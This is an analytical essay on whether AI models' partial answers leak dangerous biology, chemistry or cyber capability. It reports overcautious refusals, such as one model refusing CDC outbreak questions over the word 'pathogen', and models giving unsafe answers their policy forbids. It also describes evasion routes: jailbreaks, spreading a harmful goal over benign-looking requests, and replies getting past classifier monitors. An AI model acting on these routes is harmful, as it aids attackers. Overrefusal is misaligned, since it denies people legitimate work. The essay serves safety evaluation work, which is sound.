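# Whether partial answers from AI models leak dangerous capability in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

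## What is a partial answer, and what would it mean for one to leak?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can explain a good deal of biology, chemistry and computer security. People ask about these subjects for study, for work and out of curiosity, but a few may want to hurt someone, and a developer usually can't tell who they are from the question alone. For some years OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained its models either to answer a risky-looking request in full or to decline it. Since 2025 it has trained them to give *partial answers*, which help with a request but deliberately leave some of it out for safety. For instance, a model might explain how a class of attack on computer networks works but leave out the code. The hope is that someone with a legitimate purpose still gets most of what they need, while someone with a harmful purpose misses the part that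 would let them act. Whether this works depends on which part that person is missing, which varies from person to person.

### One question in two wordings

The standard illustration comes from Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI's paper on the newer training. They wrote two prompts about setting off a firework charge electrically from a distance. Both ask for the same technical figures, and neither mentions hurting anyone, but the first reads like an engineer's specification and the second opens by asking how to light the charge. OpenAI's o3, a model with the older training, answered the first in full, including a parts list, and refused the second in one sentence. In the reasoning it wrote before replying, o3 treated the first as a design calculation and the second as a request for instructions on an explosive or incendiary device.

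That refusal protected very little, since the other wording had already produced the figures. It also gave no help to a technician with a faulty display who happened to choose the wording that was refused. Yuan and colleagues blame the training, which taught models when to refuse but put little emphasis on what a dangerous reply would contain.

GPT-5, the model in which OpenAI introduced the newer training, handled the engineer's version differently. It declined to supply the figures or do the calculation, and explained why. It then recommended the fire-safety standards for professional displays, a licensed pyrotechnician and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draw up a checklist of questions for suppliers or a circuit template with no numbers in it. OpenAI uses the term *safe completion* for both the most helpful reply its safety policy allows and the training that produces such replies.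 Yuan and colleagues show GPT-5's reply to only one of the two wordings, so the example illustrates a different way of handling a hard prompt but doesn't show that the newer model treats both wordings alike.

### Dual-use requests and the replies they can get

The firework prompts are *dual-use*, meaning that they ask for knowledge that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a plain-language companion to the paper, instead describes a dual-use prompt as one where the user's intent is unclear. The two descriptions usually cover the same requests. For example, the paper mentions ways of recovering access to an online account, which are useful to both a locked-out owner and a hijacker. But knowledge can have both uses even when the user's intent is clear. If a user says he wants to blow up a building, OpenAI's policy calls for a polite refusal,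 even if the information he asks for is general enough that the model could have given it to someone else.

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built the test prompts in *OpenSafeIntent* around this gap. They wrote benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks, keeping each task as constant as they could so that changes in a model's reply would mostly reflect the apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues class most high-risk biology questions as dual-use. The overlap is, if anything, closer in computer security, where the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that both defenders and attackers can use automated discovery of software flaws.

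Between answering in full and saying no, a model has several options. The table applies them to the firework prompt.

| Kind of reply | What the user gets | For the firework prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Everything requested | The figures and the calculation |
| High-level answer | The requested topic, without procedures or specifics | A general account of why firing systems have safety margins |
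| Reframed answer | A concrete answer to a safer task that the model puts in place of the one requested | A finished checklist of questions for the supplier |
| Refusal with alternatives | A no, with a reason and suggestions | A no, with advice to consult a licensed professional |
| Hard refusal | A no and nothing else | One sentence of apology |

High-level and reframed answers are the two main kinds of partial answer. Most of what they leave out is *operational detail*, meaning the steps, quantities, code or fixes a person needs to carry something out. Real replies mix the kinds. GPT-5's reply about the firework starts with a refusal, then gives general guidance, and ends by offering to do two safer tasks.

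### Better than what?

A partial answer leaks, roughly, if it helps someone towards harm. That help is called *uplift*, meaning how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the other means available. The *baseline* is those other means, which might include an internet search, textbooks, or one of the many models that anyone can download free and run on their own computer. A model that repeats an encyclopaedia entry gives almost no uplift, however alarming the entry is.

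A frightening transcript therefore can't settle whether a model has leaked dangerous capability. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon-led study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, compared plans that non-experts wrote with a model against plans that others wrote with an ordinary search engine. Expert-quality instruction appeared across the domains, but the study could confirm a material gain over the search engine only in the radiological one. It also distinguished between help writing a new plan and help improving an existing one. The second seems the more natural worry with partial answers, since a person who has most of a plan may lack only one general idea.

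*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. A model can waste people's time or mislead them, in which case the uplift is zero or negative.

How much an answer adds to someone's capability depends on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, measures help with biological and chemical threats against "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", before ChatGPT existed. That wording dates from April 2025, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026. An answer that anyone can now get from a free model adds nothing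 when compared with today's free models, but it can still count as serious uplift when compared with the tools of 2021.

Both a fixed baseline and a current one can be justified. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of running uplift studies, one of whom described a "boiling frog" problem. If evaluators keep updating the baseline to match the newest tools, each new model looks like a small step, and nobody notices how much people's absolute abilities have grown. An outdated baseline, however, leaves out tools that attackers already have. The fixed baseline is probably the better guide to how dangerous AI has become overall, and the current one to what a developer gains by withholding a detail today, because withholding achieves little if an unguarded model supplies the same detail free.

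Defining a leak also requires deciding how much uplift is too much. One developer's threshold refers to "material uplift" beyond public tools, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes it for not specifying what counts as material. Gupta and colleagues ask for a gain that is both statistically significant and of meaningful size, which is clearer, but somebody still has to decide what size is meaningful.

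### Who is asking?

The same answer can be useless to one reader and useful to another. OpenAI's framework accounts for this with two danger levels for biology and chemistry. The "High" level concerns known threats and novices, whom OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. One way a model can reach the "Critical" level is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Gupta and colleagues define novices more narrowly. Their biology participants needed at least one college-level course in microbiology or a related life science, but could not have completed a degree in the field. Other tests have included people with more expertise. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, an early experiment that used the internet as its baseline, included 100 participants, half of them biologists with PhDs.

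A high-level answer leaves out procedures, which novices lack and experts often already know. An expert may gain more from a hint about which approach to pursue, and a high-level answer can contain such a hint. Withholding operational detail therefore seems to protect mainly against novices. How much that matters depends on whether AI chiefly makes existing experts more efficient or brings in people with little prior knowledge, which the *International AI Safety Report* describes as a continuing debate. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the view that expert uplift matters more and comes first. If that is right, withholding operational detail addresses the less important risk. For computer security, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) describes a significant gap in knowledge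 about how the risk is spread among attackers, particularly those below expert level.

"Novice" also has more than one meaning. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for somebody who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use one. Knowing how to do something also differs from being able to do it, and an answer can improve someone's score on a written test without improving their practical skill. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) studied this distinction in the laboratory in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*.

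### An answer that obeys the rules and still helps

OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing depends on whether a reply provides "meaningful facilitation", Yuan and colleagues' term for help that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. In one of their examples, about car theft, a model may give a broad overview of commonly known methods but not highly actionable or targeted help.

A hypothetical thief has heard of five ways to steal a car. Only one works on the cars in his street, he doesn't know which, and each takes a week to try. If he tries them in random order, he will need three weeks on average. He asks a model for an overview of how car theft has changed over the years. The reply contains no tools or steps, but it includes the fact that modern cars have made three of his five methods obsolete. He now has two left to try, which will take him a week and a half on average.

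Every sentence of that reply could appear in a newspaper feature, and a grader applying the rule about broad overviews would pass it, yet it has halved the thief's work. In other circumstances the same text would give little or no help. If an insurance company's website carries the same history, the uplift is only the ten minutes or so he would have spent finding it. A professional thief would already know it, and a clumsy one would save time but still be unable to carry out the method that works.

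On a literal reading, the reply perhaps did break the policy, since it materially lowered a barrier. But a grader sees only the prompt and the reply, and can't know about the five methods, the street or the website. A developer therefore has to turn a principle about effects in the world into rules about text, and some replies will follow the rules but still have the effects the principle is meant to prevent. *Leakage* means uplift towards a harmful goal that comes from answers the safety policy allows.

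### Three different complaints

Critics of partial answers can mean that a single partial answer helps someone do harm, that many of them help when combined, or that models fail to withhold what their policy forbids. People often confuse these three claims, and evidence for one may be little help in judging the others.

The car thief's overview is a case of a single answer helping. Uppaal and colleagues found that high-level answers on risky topics are not reliably safe, which gives some support to the worry that a single answer can help. But they relied on an *autograder*, a language model that scores other models' answers, and its rating of a text as harmful is much weaker evidence than a measurement of what a person did with the text.

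Now suppose the thief comes back on other days and asks how car alarms work, and later how the police trace stolen vehicles. Each time he gets a harmless overview. *Accumulation* is the combining of several allowed answers, from one conversation or many, toward one goal. It can happen without any single reply being at fault. Che, Poveda and colleagues study a version of it in computer security. Their paper, *Script Kiddie Uplift*, tests whether models help low-skilled attackers when a harmful goal is presented as a series of benign-looking requests. A benchmark like *OpenSafeIntent*, which scores one reply at a time, can't detect accumulation.

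If the model instead gives the thief working instructions, it has failed to follow the policy. That may well be the most dangerous outcome, but it doesn't show whether the policy would have been adequate had the model followed it. Only help from allowed answers, alone or in combination, is leakage in the strict sense.

Uppaal and colleagues studied such failures by collecting the dual-use prompts on which a model had given an unsafe reply. They showed the same model each prompt again, without its earlier reply, and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. Sometimes the model chose an unrestricted answer, which suggests it had missed the risk. In other cases it chose a limited answer or a refusal, so it had identified the right course but not followed it. They call this a "policy-execution failure", and they saw it more often in GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model with safe-completion training.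 However, the autograder applied the researchers' own standard of harm, and OpenAI's policy may have permitted some of the replies it marked as unsafe. Any of those permitted replies that gave someone uplift would belong in the same category as the car thief's overview.

The complaints also need different fixes. Better training can reduce failures to withhold, and so can a *classifier*, a separate model that checks prompts or answers and can block them. But a model that obeyed its policy perfectly would still have given the thief his overview. To prevent that, the developer would have to tighten the policy, which would make the model less helpful to everyone who asks about car theft for an ordinary reason. Even a tighter policy might not catch a thief who spreads his questions over several weeks, because the evidence against him is in the whole series of conversations and can't be found by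 checking one message at a time.

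## How are models trained to give partial answers, and what did the tests find?

OpenAI's safe-completion training has two stages. A model first learns from written examples how to reason about a safety policy and choose a suitable kind of reply. It then answers many more prompts, and the training reinforces answers that score well on both helpfulness and safety. Yuan and colleagues describe both stages and report the main tests of the method.

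### Learning the policy from examples

The method builds on *deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models. Deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about a written content policy in its *chain of thought*, the working the model writes before its reply.

Every safety-related prompt in the training set belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a document that defines safe and unsafe replies. To make a training example, the researchers attach that document to the prompt and tell a reasoning model to consult it before answering. They record the chain of thought and the answer, and a second model, which also has the document, filters out examples with unsafe answers. They then train the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer without the document, so it has to learn the policy well enough to apply it from memory.

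In deliberative alignment, the instruction attached to the prompt told the model to decide between complying and refusing. Safe-completion training offers three choices:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- high-level guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it outright
- a refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives, if the model can't safely meet even part of the request.

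The paper also uses "safe-completion" to mean only the middle choice, although any of the three can be the most helpful reply the policy allows. In one of its training examples, which ends in a refusal, a user asks whether he can pay for some gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds hidden in his bag. The chain of thought classifies this as a request for help with theft, cites the policy's ban on highly actionable instructions, and includes a sketch of the reply. The answer declines the request, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

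### From "advice or instructions" to "meaningful facilitation"

Partial answers would be of little use under a policy with only two categories of request. OpenAI's earlier policy was close to that, requiring the model to refuse any prompt that sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing or came too near to doing so. Yuan and colleagues think this policy suited early models, such as the first version of GPT-4 in 2023, but that newer reasoning models can make finer distinctions.

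The rewritten policy is instead based on whether the reply would meaningfully facilitate harm. A reply can do that by giving procedural guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data, or ideas. Highly actionable or targeted help of these kinds counts as unsafe, and more general help counts as safe. For requests close to the line, the policy has an "allowed (with restrictions)" category, under which the model may give a summary or general best practices where it would once have refused.

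On some topics, the public now gets information that the old policy withheld. That seems sensible for most questions about car theft. Ideas are probably the hardest of the four kinds of help to police, because a grader can spot specific troubleshooting advice more easily than a general hint that happens to help an expert.

### One score for helpfulness and safety

The examples give the model a starting point, and reinforcement learning refines it. The model writes answers to safety-related prompts, two scoring models rate each answer, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. One scoring model rates safety, *s*, and the other rates helpfulness, *h*, each from 0 to 1. The reward, *r*, is the product of the two:

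*r* = *h* × *s*

An answer that fully complies with the policy gets *s* = 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline violation of low severity gets a value in between. Helpfulness can be direct, when the answer does what the user asked, or indirect, when it offers good alternatives or a clear and well-reasoned refusal. The helpfulness model gives a single score, which is high if the answer is helpful in either way.

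Because the usefulness and safety scores are multiplied, a high score on one can't make up for a score near zero on the other. Working instructions for a crime get no reward because they are unsafe, and a one-line refusal gets almost none because it is barely useful. The older training rewarded a correct refusal on its own, so it did little to encourage models to add anything more.

Suppose someone asks how thieves steal cars. All the scores in this table are invented for illustration.

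| Reply | *h* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Working instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad overview | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Overview with slightly more detail than the policy allows | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Overview with a useful hint that the policy allows | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |

The overview that goes slightly too far scores 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the broad overview that stays within the policy, because the extra detail raised helpfulness by a third and lowered safety by only 15%. With these helpfulness scores, a small violation scores higher than the broad overview whenever *s* stays above 0.75 (0.60 divided by 0.80).

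Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximizing helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but their formula is looser, because a gain in helpfulness can offset a small loss of safety. A strict version would give zero to any answer with *s* below 1, penalizing a trivial slip as heavily as a bomb recipe. It would also penalize many acceptable answers, because the safety scores come from a fallible model. Models would probably learn to refuse too much, which is the problem OpenAI set out to solve. Safe RLHF, an earlier method that the paper cites, falls between the two. It sets a limit on harm, and the penalty grows for as long as the model exceeds that limit. Yuan and colleagues say that Anthropic, a rival developer, trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to favour replies that both comply with its policy and help more, but without an explicit formula like OpenAI's to combine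 the two.

How often real training rewards a small violation depends on how quickly *s* falls as detail increases, but the paper gives no scored examples. If the safety model had scored the over-detailed overview at 0.5, that answer's reward would have been 0.40, and the broad overview would have earned more. A good reframed answer might earn more than either. For instance, a checklist for protecting one's own car could get an *h* of 0.75 for indirect helpfulness without lowering *s*.

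The bottom row of the table matters most for leakage. An example might be the history of car theft that told a thief which of his methods were obsolete. The policy allows every sentence, so *s* is 1, and the hint makes the answer more helpful, so the reward is the highest in the table. This training pushes a model towards the most informative answer the policy permits. If the policy mistakenly permits harmful details, a well-trained model will include them when they make the answer more helpful.

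The reward also leaves out what the user already knows. Let *p*(*K*) be the chance that a person with knowledge *K* can carry out some harmful act using the other means available. The uplift from an answer *a* is then *p*(*K* + *a*) − *p*(*K*). Both scoring models receive only the prompt and the final reply, so *s* has no term for *K*. The prompt may include earlier turns of the same conversation, as it did for the graders in the tests, but it doesn't include other conversations, other accounts or anything the person has read on the web. Adding a term for *K* would be hard because the developer usually doesn't know it.

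### What the comparisons found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. For the controlled pair, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, intending them to differ only in safety training. The production pair was two models OpenAI had released to the public, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking (the reasoning version of GPT-5). The production comparison is more realistic but harder to interpret, because those models also differ in design, training data and general ability.

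The main test used about 9,000 anonymized prompts from ChatGPT traffic. About two-thirds fell under illicit activity, a category that included biology and cybersecurity, and the rest concerned hate speech, sexual content and sensitive information. Each model answered every prompt four times. An autograder marked each answer safe or unsafe according to the policy, and rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4. It also classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious.

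In the controlled pair, the safe-completion version was safer than the refusal version on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. It was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably mild. It was also slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and its helpfulness score was more than a full point higher on malicious ones. A model can gain a point or two on malicious prompts without complying, because a hard refusal scores 1, a refusal that explains the danger scores 2, and one that offers useful alternatives can score 3.

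The two production models differed more. GPT-5 Thinking's safety score was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological risk. Fully detailed answers to many of them could have greatly helped someone planning harm. The researchers also included prompts that only looked dangerous, to catch needless refusals. The controlled pair scored the same on safety, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than o3 on both measures, but those two models differ in many other ways, so some of GPT-5's advantage may come from its greater general ability or from other changes in its training.

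The researchers also had another autograder, working without the policy, rate the unsafe answers by how severe the potential harm was and how likely it was to happen. On the biology prompts, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were of moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high). GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so its serious failures were rarer. The lower share alone would not show this, because a model could also lower its share by adding mild failures.

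Finally, Yuan and colleagues had people compare the models in pairs. They drew 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour from the same pool and, for each prompt, showed reviewers one anonymous reply from each model. Three to five reviewers judged each comparison. They rated each reply's safety from 0 to 3, where 2 or 3 counted as safe, and chose the more helpful reply or called a tie.

| Human ratings | Controlled, refusal | Controlled, safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
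|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Average safety (0–3) | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

Replies with the lowest safety rating became a third less common in the controlled pair and half as common in the production pair. The reviewers also tended to prefer the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together.

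### Could these tests have detected leakage?

The results are fairly good evidence that models with the new training break OpenAI's policy less severely than models trained to refuse, and that in most of the tests they break it no more often. The results are much weaker evidence about whether partial answers leak dangerous capability.

The main safety grader marked an answer unsafe only if it violated the policy. It therefore counted any high-level answer that the policy allows as safe, however much that answer might help someone cause harm, and could not detect leakage from such answers. The graders probably applied the new policy, which allows some things that the old one didn't. If so, they judged GPT-5 by the rules it was trained on, but o3 by rules that OpenAI had changed since training it.

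The grader that rated severity did not have the policy, so it could have found harm in answers that the policy permitted. But Yuan and colleagues report its ratings only for answers that the policy grader had already marked unsafe. The fall from 42.7% to 14.7% therefore shows that GPT-5's violations were milder, but not whether the policy itself was strict enough. Yuan and colleagues could have run the same grader on the answers marked safe. An autograder's ratings would not have settled whether the policy was strict enough, but many high severity ratings would have suggested that it was not.

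The human reviewers partly fill this gap. They judged the replies without seeing the policy, and their instructions defined safety only as the risk of enabling harm, so they could mark down a reply that the policy permitted. Their safety ratings rose slightly when the model gave partial answers instead of hard refusals. This is the paper's best evidence that the permitted content is not obviously dangerous.

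Even so, reviewers rated replies from safe-completion models unsafe or borderline unsafe about one time in ten. Some of those replies presumably broke the policy, while others may have been permitted answers that still worried the reviewers. The paper doesn't give the number of replies that passed the policy grader but that reviewers rated unsafe or borderline unsafe. That number would be direct evidence about leakage.

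OpenAI recruited reviewers with a strong record on knowledge-worker tasks and did not select them for knowledge of virology or computer intrusion. An educated general reader can recognize step-by-step instructions, but would probably miss a remark that saves a specialist a month of work and might be alarmed by information found in standard textbooks. The reviewers also judged each prompt on its own, so the test did not measure whether partial answers to several prompts could add up to dangerous help.

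### What OpenAI reports about later models

OpenAI publishes a *system card*, a report on safety tests and safeguards, with each major model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) attributes a significant improvement on illicit prompts in GPT-5's fast, non-reasoning version, compared with GPT-4o, to safe-completion training. The same version did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, which OpenAI did not attribute to the new training. The training may have caused the improvement and not the declines, but comparing two whole models can't confirm this. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same.

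OpenAI has since begun using the name "safe completions" for its tests as well as its training. In August 2026, it still listed its tests of GPT-5.6 on difficult real conversations under "Disallowed Content". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September, lists the same kind of test under "Safe Completions". The main measure is the "safe completion rate", the rate at which the model's replies and actions are not disallowed by OpenAI's policies. A hard refusal would therefore count as a safe completion, even though it is seldom the most helpful reply the policy allows. A high rate shows that a model kept to the policy, but not how often it gave partial answers or whether those answers leaked.

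The card also has separate results for biology and cybersecurity. These show how the models behave on their own, without the classifiers that also guard the public versions. GPT-5.6 Sol was GPT-6 Astra's predecessor, and GPT-6 Sol is a cheaper alternative to Astra. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe risk: safe replies | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
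| Biology, dual-use: safe replies | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| Biology, benign: no needless refusal | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.964 |
| Cybersecurity, real chats: average safety | 0.928 | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.957 |

On dual-use biology prompts, unsafe replies fell from about 9% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3% with Astra, while refusals of benign biology prompts rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. That may be true across all topics, but in biology Astra refused more harmless prompts. In cybersecurity chats, both GPT-6 models scored slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol.

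The larger change is in resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts that people or other models write to get round safety training. On a set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol withheld unsafe help 5.8% of the time and Astra 97.3%. OpenAI built the set to defeat its earlier models, so the low figure exaggerates how easily GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed in ordinary use. The gain is still large, and half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. But Astra improved at withholding what the policy forbids, which does not change the effect of the answers the policy permits.

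One test in the Astra card used a list of requests that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, thought a model should refuse. Astra, with safeguards on, refused 82.9% of them, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio counted a reply as a refusal if it didn't substantively answer the question, so an evasive or very general reply could count as one. Astra gave substantive answers to the remaining requests, roughly one in six. Some of those answers may have been harmless, and SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that answers which aren't refusals vary a good deal in risk. But they are worth examining for leakage, because OpenAI's safeguards allowed them even though an outside group thought the model should refuse.

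OpenAI has also begun to use information that the reward in the 2025 paper leaves out. It trained Astra with a second, more cautious boundary for biology, which OpenAI can switch on in high-risk situations. With this boundary on, Astra holds back on a wider range of dual-use prompts, and it scored 0.977 for safe completion in OpenAI's test. For conversations about self-harm and violence, OpenAI tested Astra with a safeguard that gathers warning signs from several conversations. Both measures let the reply depend on more than the current prompt, though neither fully shows the developer what a user already knows.

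The trained behaviour can also change from one version to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the model that OpenAI released in November 2026. With the biological classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests in SecureBio's benchmark on evading biosecurity screening. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused with the classifiers off. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so those safeguards would probably have protected the public anyway, but for a time that protection depended largely on the classifiers.

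## Where do developers draw the line in biology and chemistry?

OpenAI lets its models explain biology to anyone but tries to stop them from guiding the public through risky laboratory work, according to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). Under this approach, the models refuse requests that are openly about making a bioweapon, and answer dual-use requests about virology, immunology or genetic engineering without giving actionable steps. OpenAI thought two kinds of help especially risky in the wrong hands: detailed step-by-step instructions and *wet-lab troubleshooting*, or working out why a hands-on experiment failed.

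OpenAI wrote this rule mainly with novices in mind. It wanted replies to offer "high-level insights that support expert understanding" without enough detail for a novice to misuse. It accepted that this would be overcautious for many members of the public, and planned to give vetted institutions fuller help.

### OpenAI's three categories

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, the system card for a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks, followed in July 2025 with a more exact classification of three main categories.

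| Category | What it covers | Reply to the public | Reply to vetted organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Help with almost no legitimate use, such as evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, or making an attack more effective | Refusal | Refusal |
| High-risk dual use | Help that makes a real difference to designing, modifying, growing, stabilizing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent | Nothing detailed or actionable | Detailed answer |
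| Low-risk dual use | General explanations and conceptual overviews | Answer | Answer |

This is roughly the "meaningful facilitation" test applied to biology. The boundary between the two dual-use categories depends on the kind of help and hardly at all on the user's stated purpose. If a vaccine researcher and a terrorist ask how to grow the same virus, their requests fall into the same category, and OpenAI acknowledges that the high-risk category includes work on vaccines and medicines. A reply is also no longer low-risk if it would directly help someone obtain materials for high-risk work.

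None of the three definitions mentions choosing which agent to use. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tests chatbots for biological risks, often by posing as a version of himself. According to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), Google's Gemini gave him a list of five pathogens that could harm the cattle industry, with an estimate of the economic damage from each. The list contains no laboratory procedure, and an agriculture ministry might want it, but choosing a target is also part of planning an attack. Under OpenAI's categories, the list could count as a conceptual overview or as help with an attack, depending only on the user's apparent purpose.

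The classification also fits novices better than experts. OpenAI identified two ways a model could contribute to biological harm, by helping novices produce a known threat or by helping experts do so, and the trained model follows the same rule for both. Keeping procedures from experts does little to stop them, so OpenAI must rely more on refusing their weaponization requests and noticing suspicious accounts. It estimated that an attacker would have to question the model for weeks or months, which would at least give OpenAI time to notice.

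### How Google and Anthropic defend their boundaries

In April 2026 The New York Times reported on chatbot transcripts that scientists had shared. The chatbots described how to acquire genetic material, assemble dangerous pathogens and spread them in public places, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026).

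That defence applies a different test from OpenAI's own categories. A published laboratory protocol is public but also actionable, and if it concerns a dangerous virus, OpenAI's rules require the model to withhold the details. The companies are right that repeating public facts usually gives little uplift, but a reply that gathers such facts from forty papers and puts them in order may save someone months.

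Esvelt wants developers to withhold a much wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users.

Anthropic added precautions when it released Claude 4 in May 2025 because of the risk that the model could help spread biological and nuclear threats (Axios, *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). Its most recent models restrict biological research queries that people could misuse (Bettelheim and Owens, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, 2026). After finding suspected misuse by researchers, some of them working on dangerous viruses, Anthropic concluded that protecting such content would require "account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy". It associates such research with "state actors of concern", so its concern extends to skilled scientists as well as novices.

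A stricter boundary can block legitimate work. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian news report, describes how the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wanted to use Claude to trace a virus outbreak on a cruise ship, but Claude reportedly refused questions containing the word "pathogen". If the word alone caused the refusals, the safeguard was restricting a whole topic, whether or not the answers would have contained operational detail.

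### What the monitor adds to the trained model

OpenAI enforces its boundary first through training and then through a *monitor* made up of classifiers. On ChatGPT Agent, a fast classifier flagged content about biology. A slower reasoning model then assigned the reply to one of the categories and determined whether the user could see it. The monitor checked the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

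OpenAI reported each stage's *recall*, the share of relevant content it caught, and *precision*, the share of flagged content that was relevant. The topic classifier had 96% recall and 74% precision. The reasoning model had 84% recall and 65% precision, so about a third of the replies it flagged were acceptable. OpenAI chose to catch more dangerous content even though this meant blocking some harmless content. It also made the reasoning model's test deliberately hard by including borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed.

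When experts with relevant PhDs tried to get forbidden biological information from ChatGPT Agent, the model alone gave an unsafe reply about 12% of the time. The two stages of the monitor together would catch about 80% of those replies (0.96 × 0.84). As a rough estimate, about 2.4% of attempts would succeed if the monitor's mistakes were independent of the model's. The true figure could be higher, because a prompt that gets past the model may also get past the monitor, or lower, because ordinary users don't try nearly as hard as the testers did.

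That is some way from the "near perfection" that OpenAI told Axios it needed. But in the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI says it is less concerned about one reply getting past one layer, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. On this view, refusals, blocks and bans only have to make the whole project slow and difficult. This seems reasonable if the attacker is a novice who needs help with everything, but it is less reassuring if the attacker has nearly finished and lacks one thing, like the car thief who only needed to know which of his methods were obsolete.

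By September 2026 OpenAI had added *activation classifiers*, which look for warning signs in the model's internal activity as it writes. If they find any, the system pauses the reply and runs a separate check, then either blocks the reply or lets it continue.

### Where the two boundaries differ

On Astra, OpenAI deliberately makes the monitor stricter than the trained model, to restrict some higher-risk dual-use help that the model might otherwise give. OpenAI's examples include troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment, improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, and scaling up a restricted process.

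Astra's test results give some idea of what the model would answer without the monitor. OpenAI scored it on four sets of laboratory questions, then recalculated each score with refusals counted as correct. The difference between the two scores is roughly the share of questions that Astra refused or didn't fully answer.

| Questions | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Implied share withheld |
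|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in commonly published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 4% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 7% |
| Errors in experts' own unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 15% |
| Obscure and hands-on knowledge relevant to making a biological threat | 63.3% | 90.0% | 27% |

Astra withheld the largest share of its answers on questions about creating biological threats. It withheld only about 7% on virology troubleshooting, where it scored well above 31%, OpenAI's baseline for a strong human expert. Wet-lab troubleshooting was one of the two kinds of help that OpenAI called risky in 2025. The results suggest that the trained model will help with a good deal of troubleshooting and that the monitor has to stop the riskier part. They don't show that Astra would guide a novice through a dangerous experiment, because the virology questions were multiple-choice and many may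 have concerned fairly safe work.

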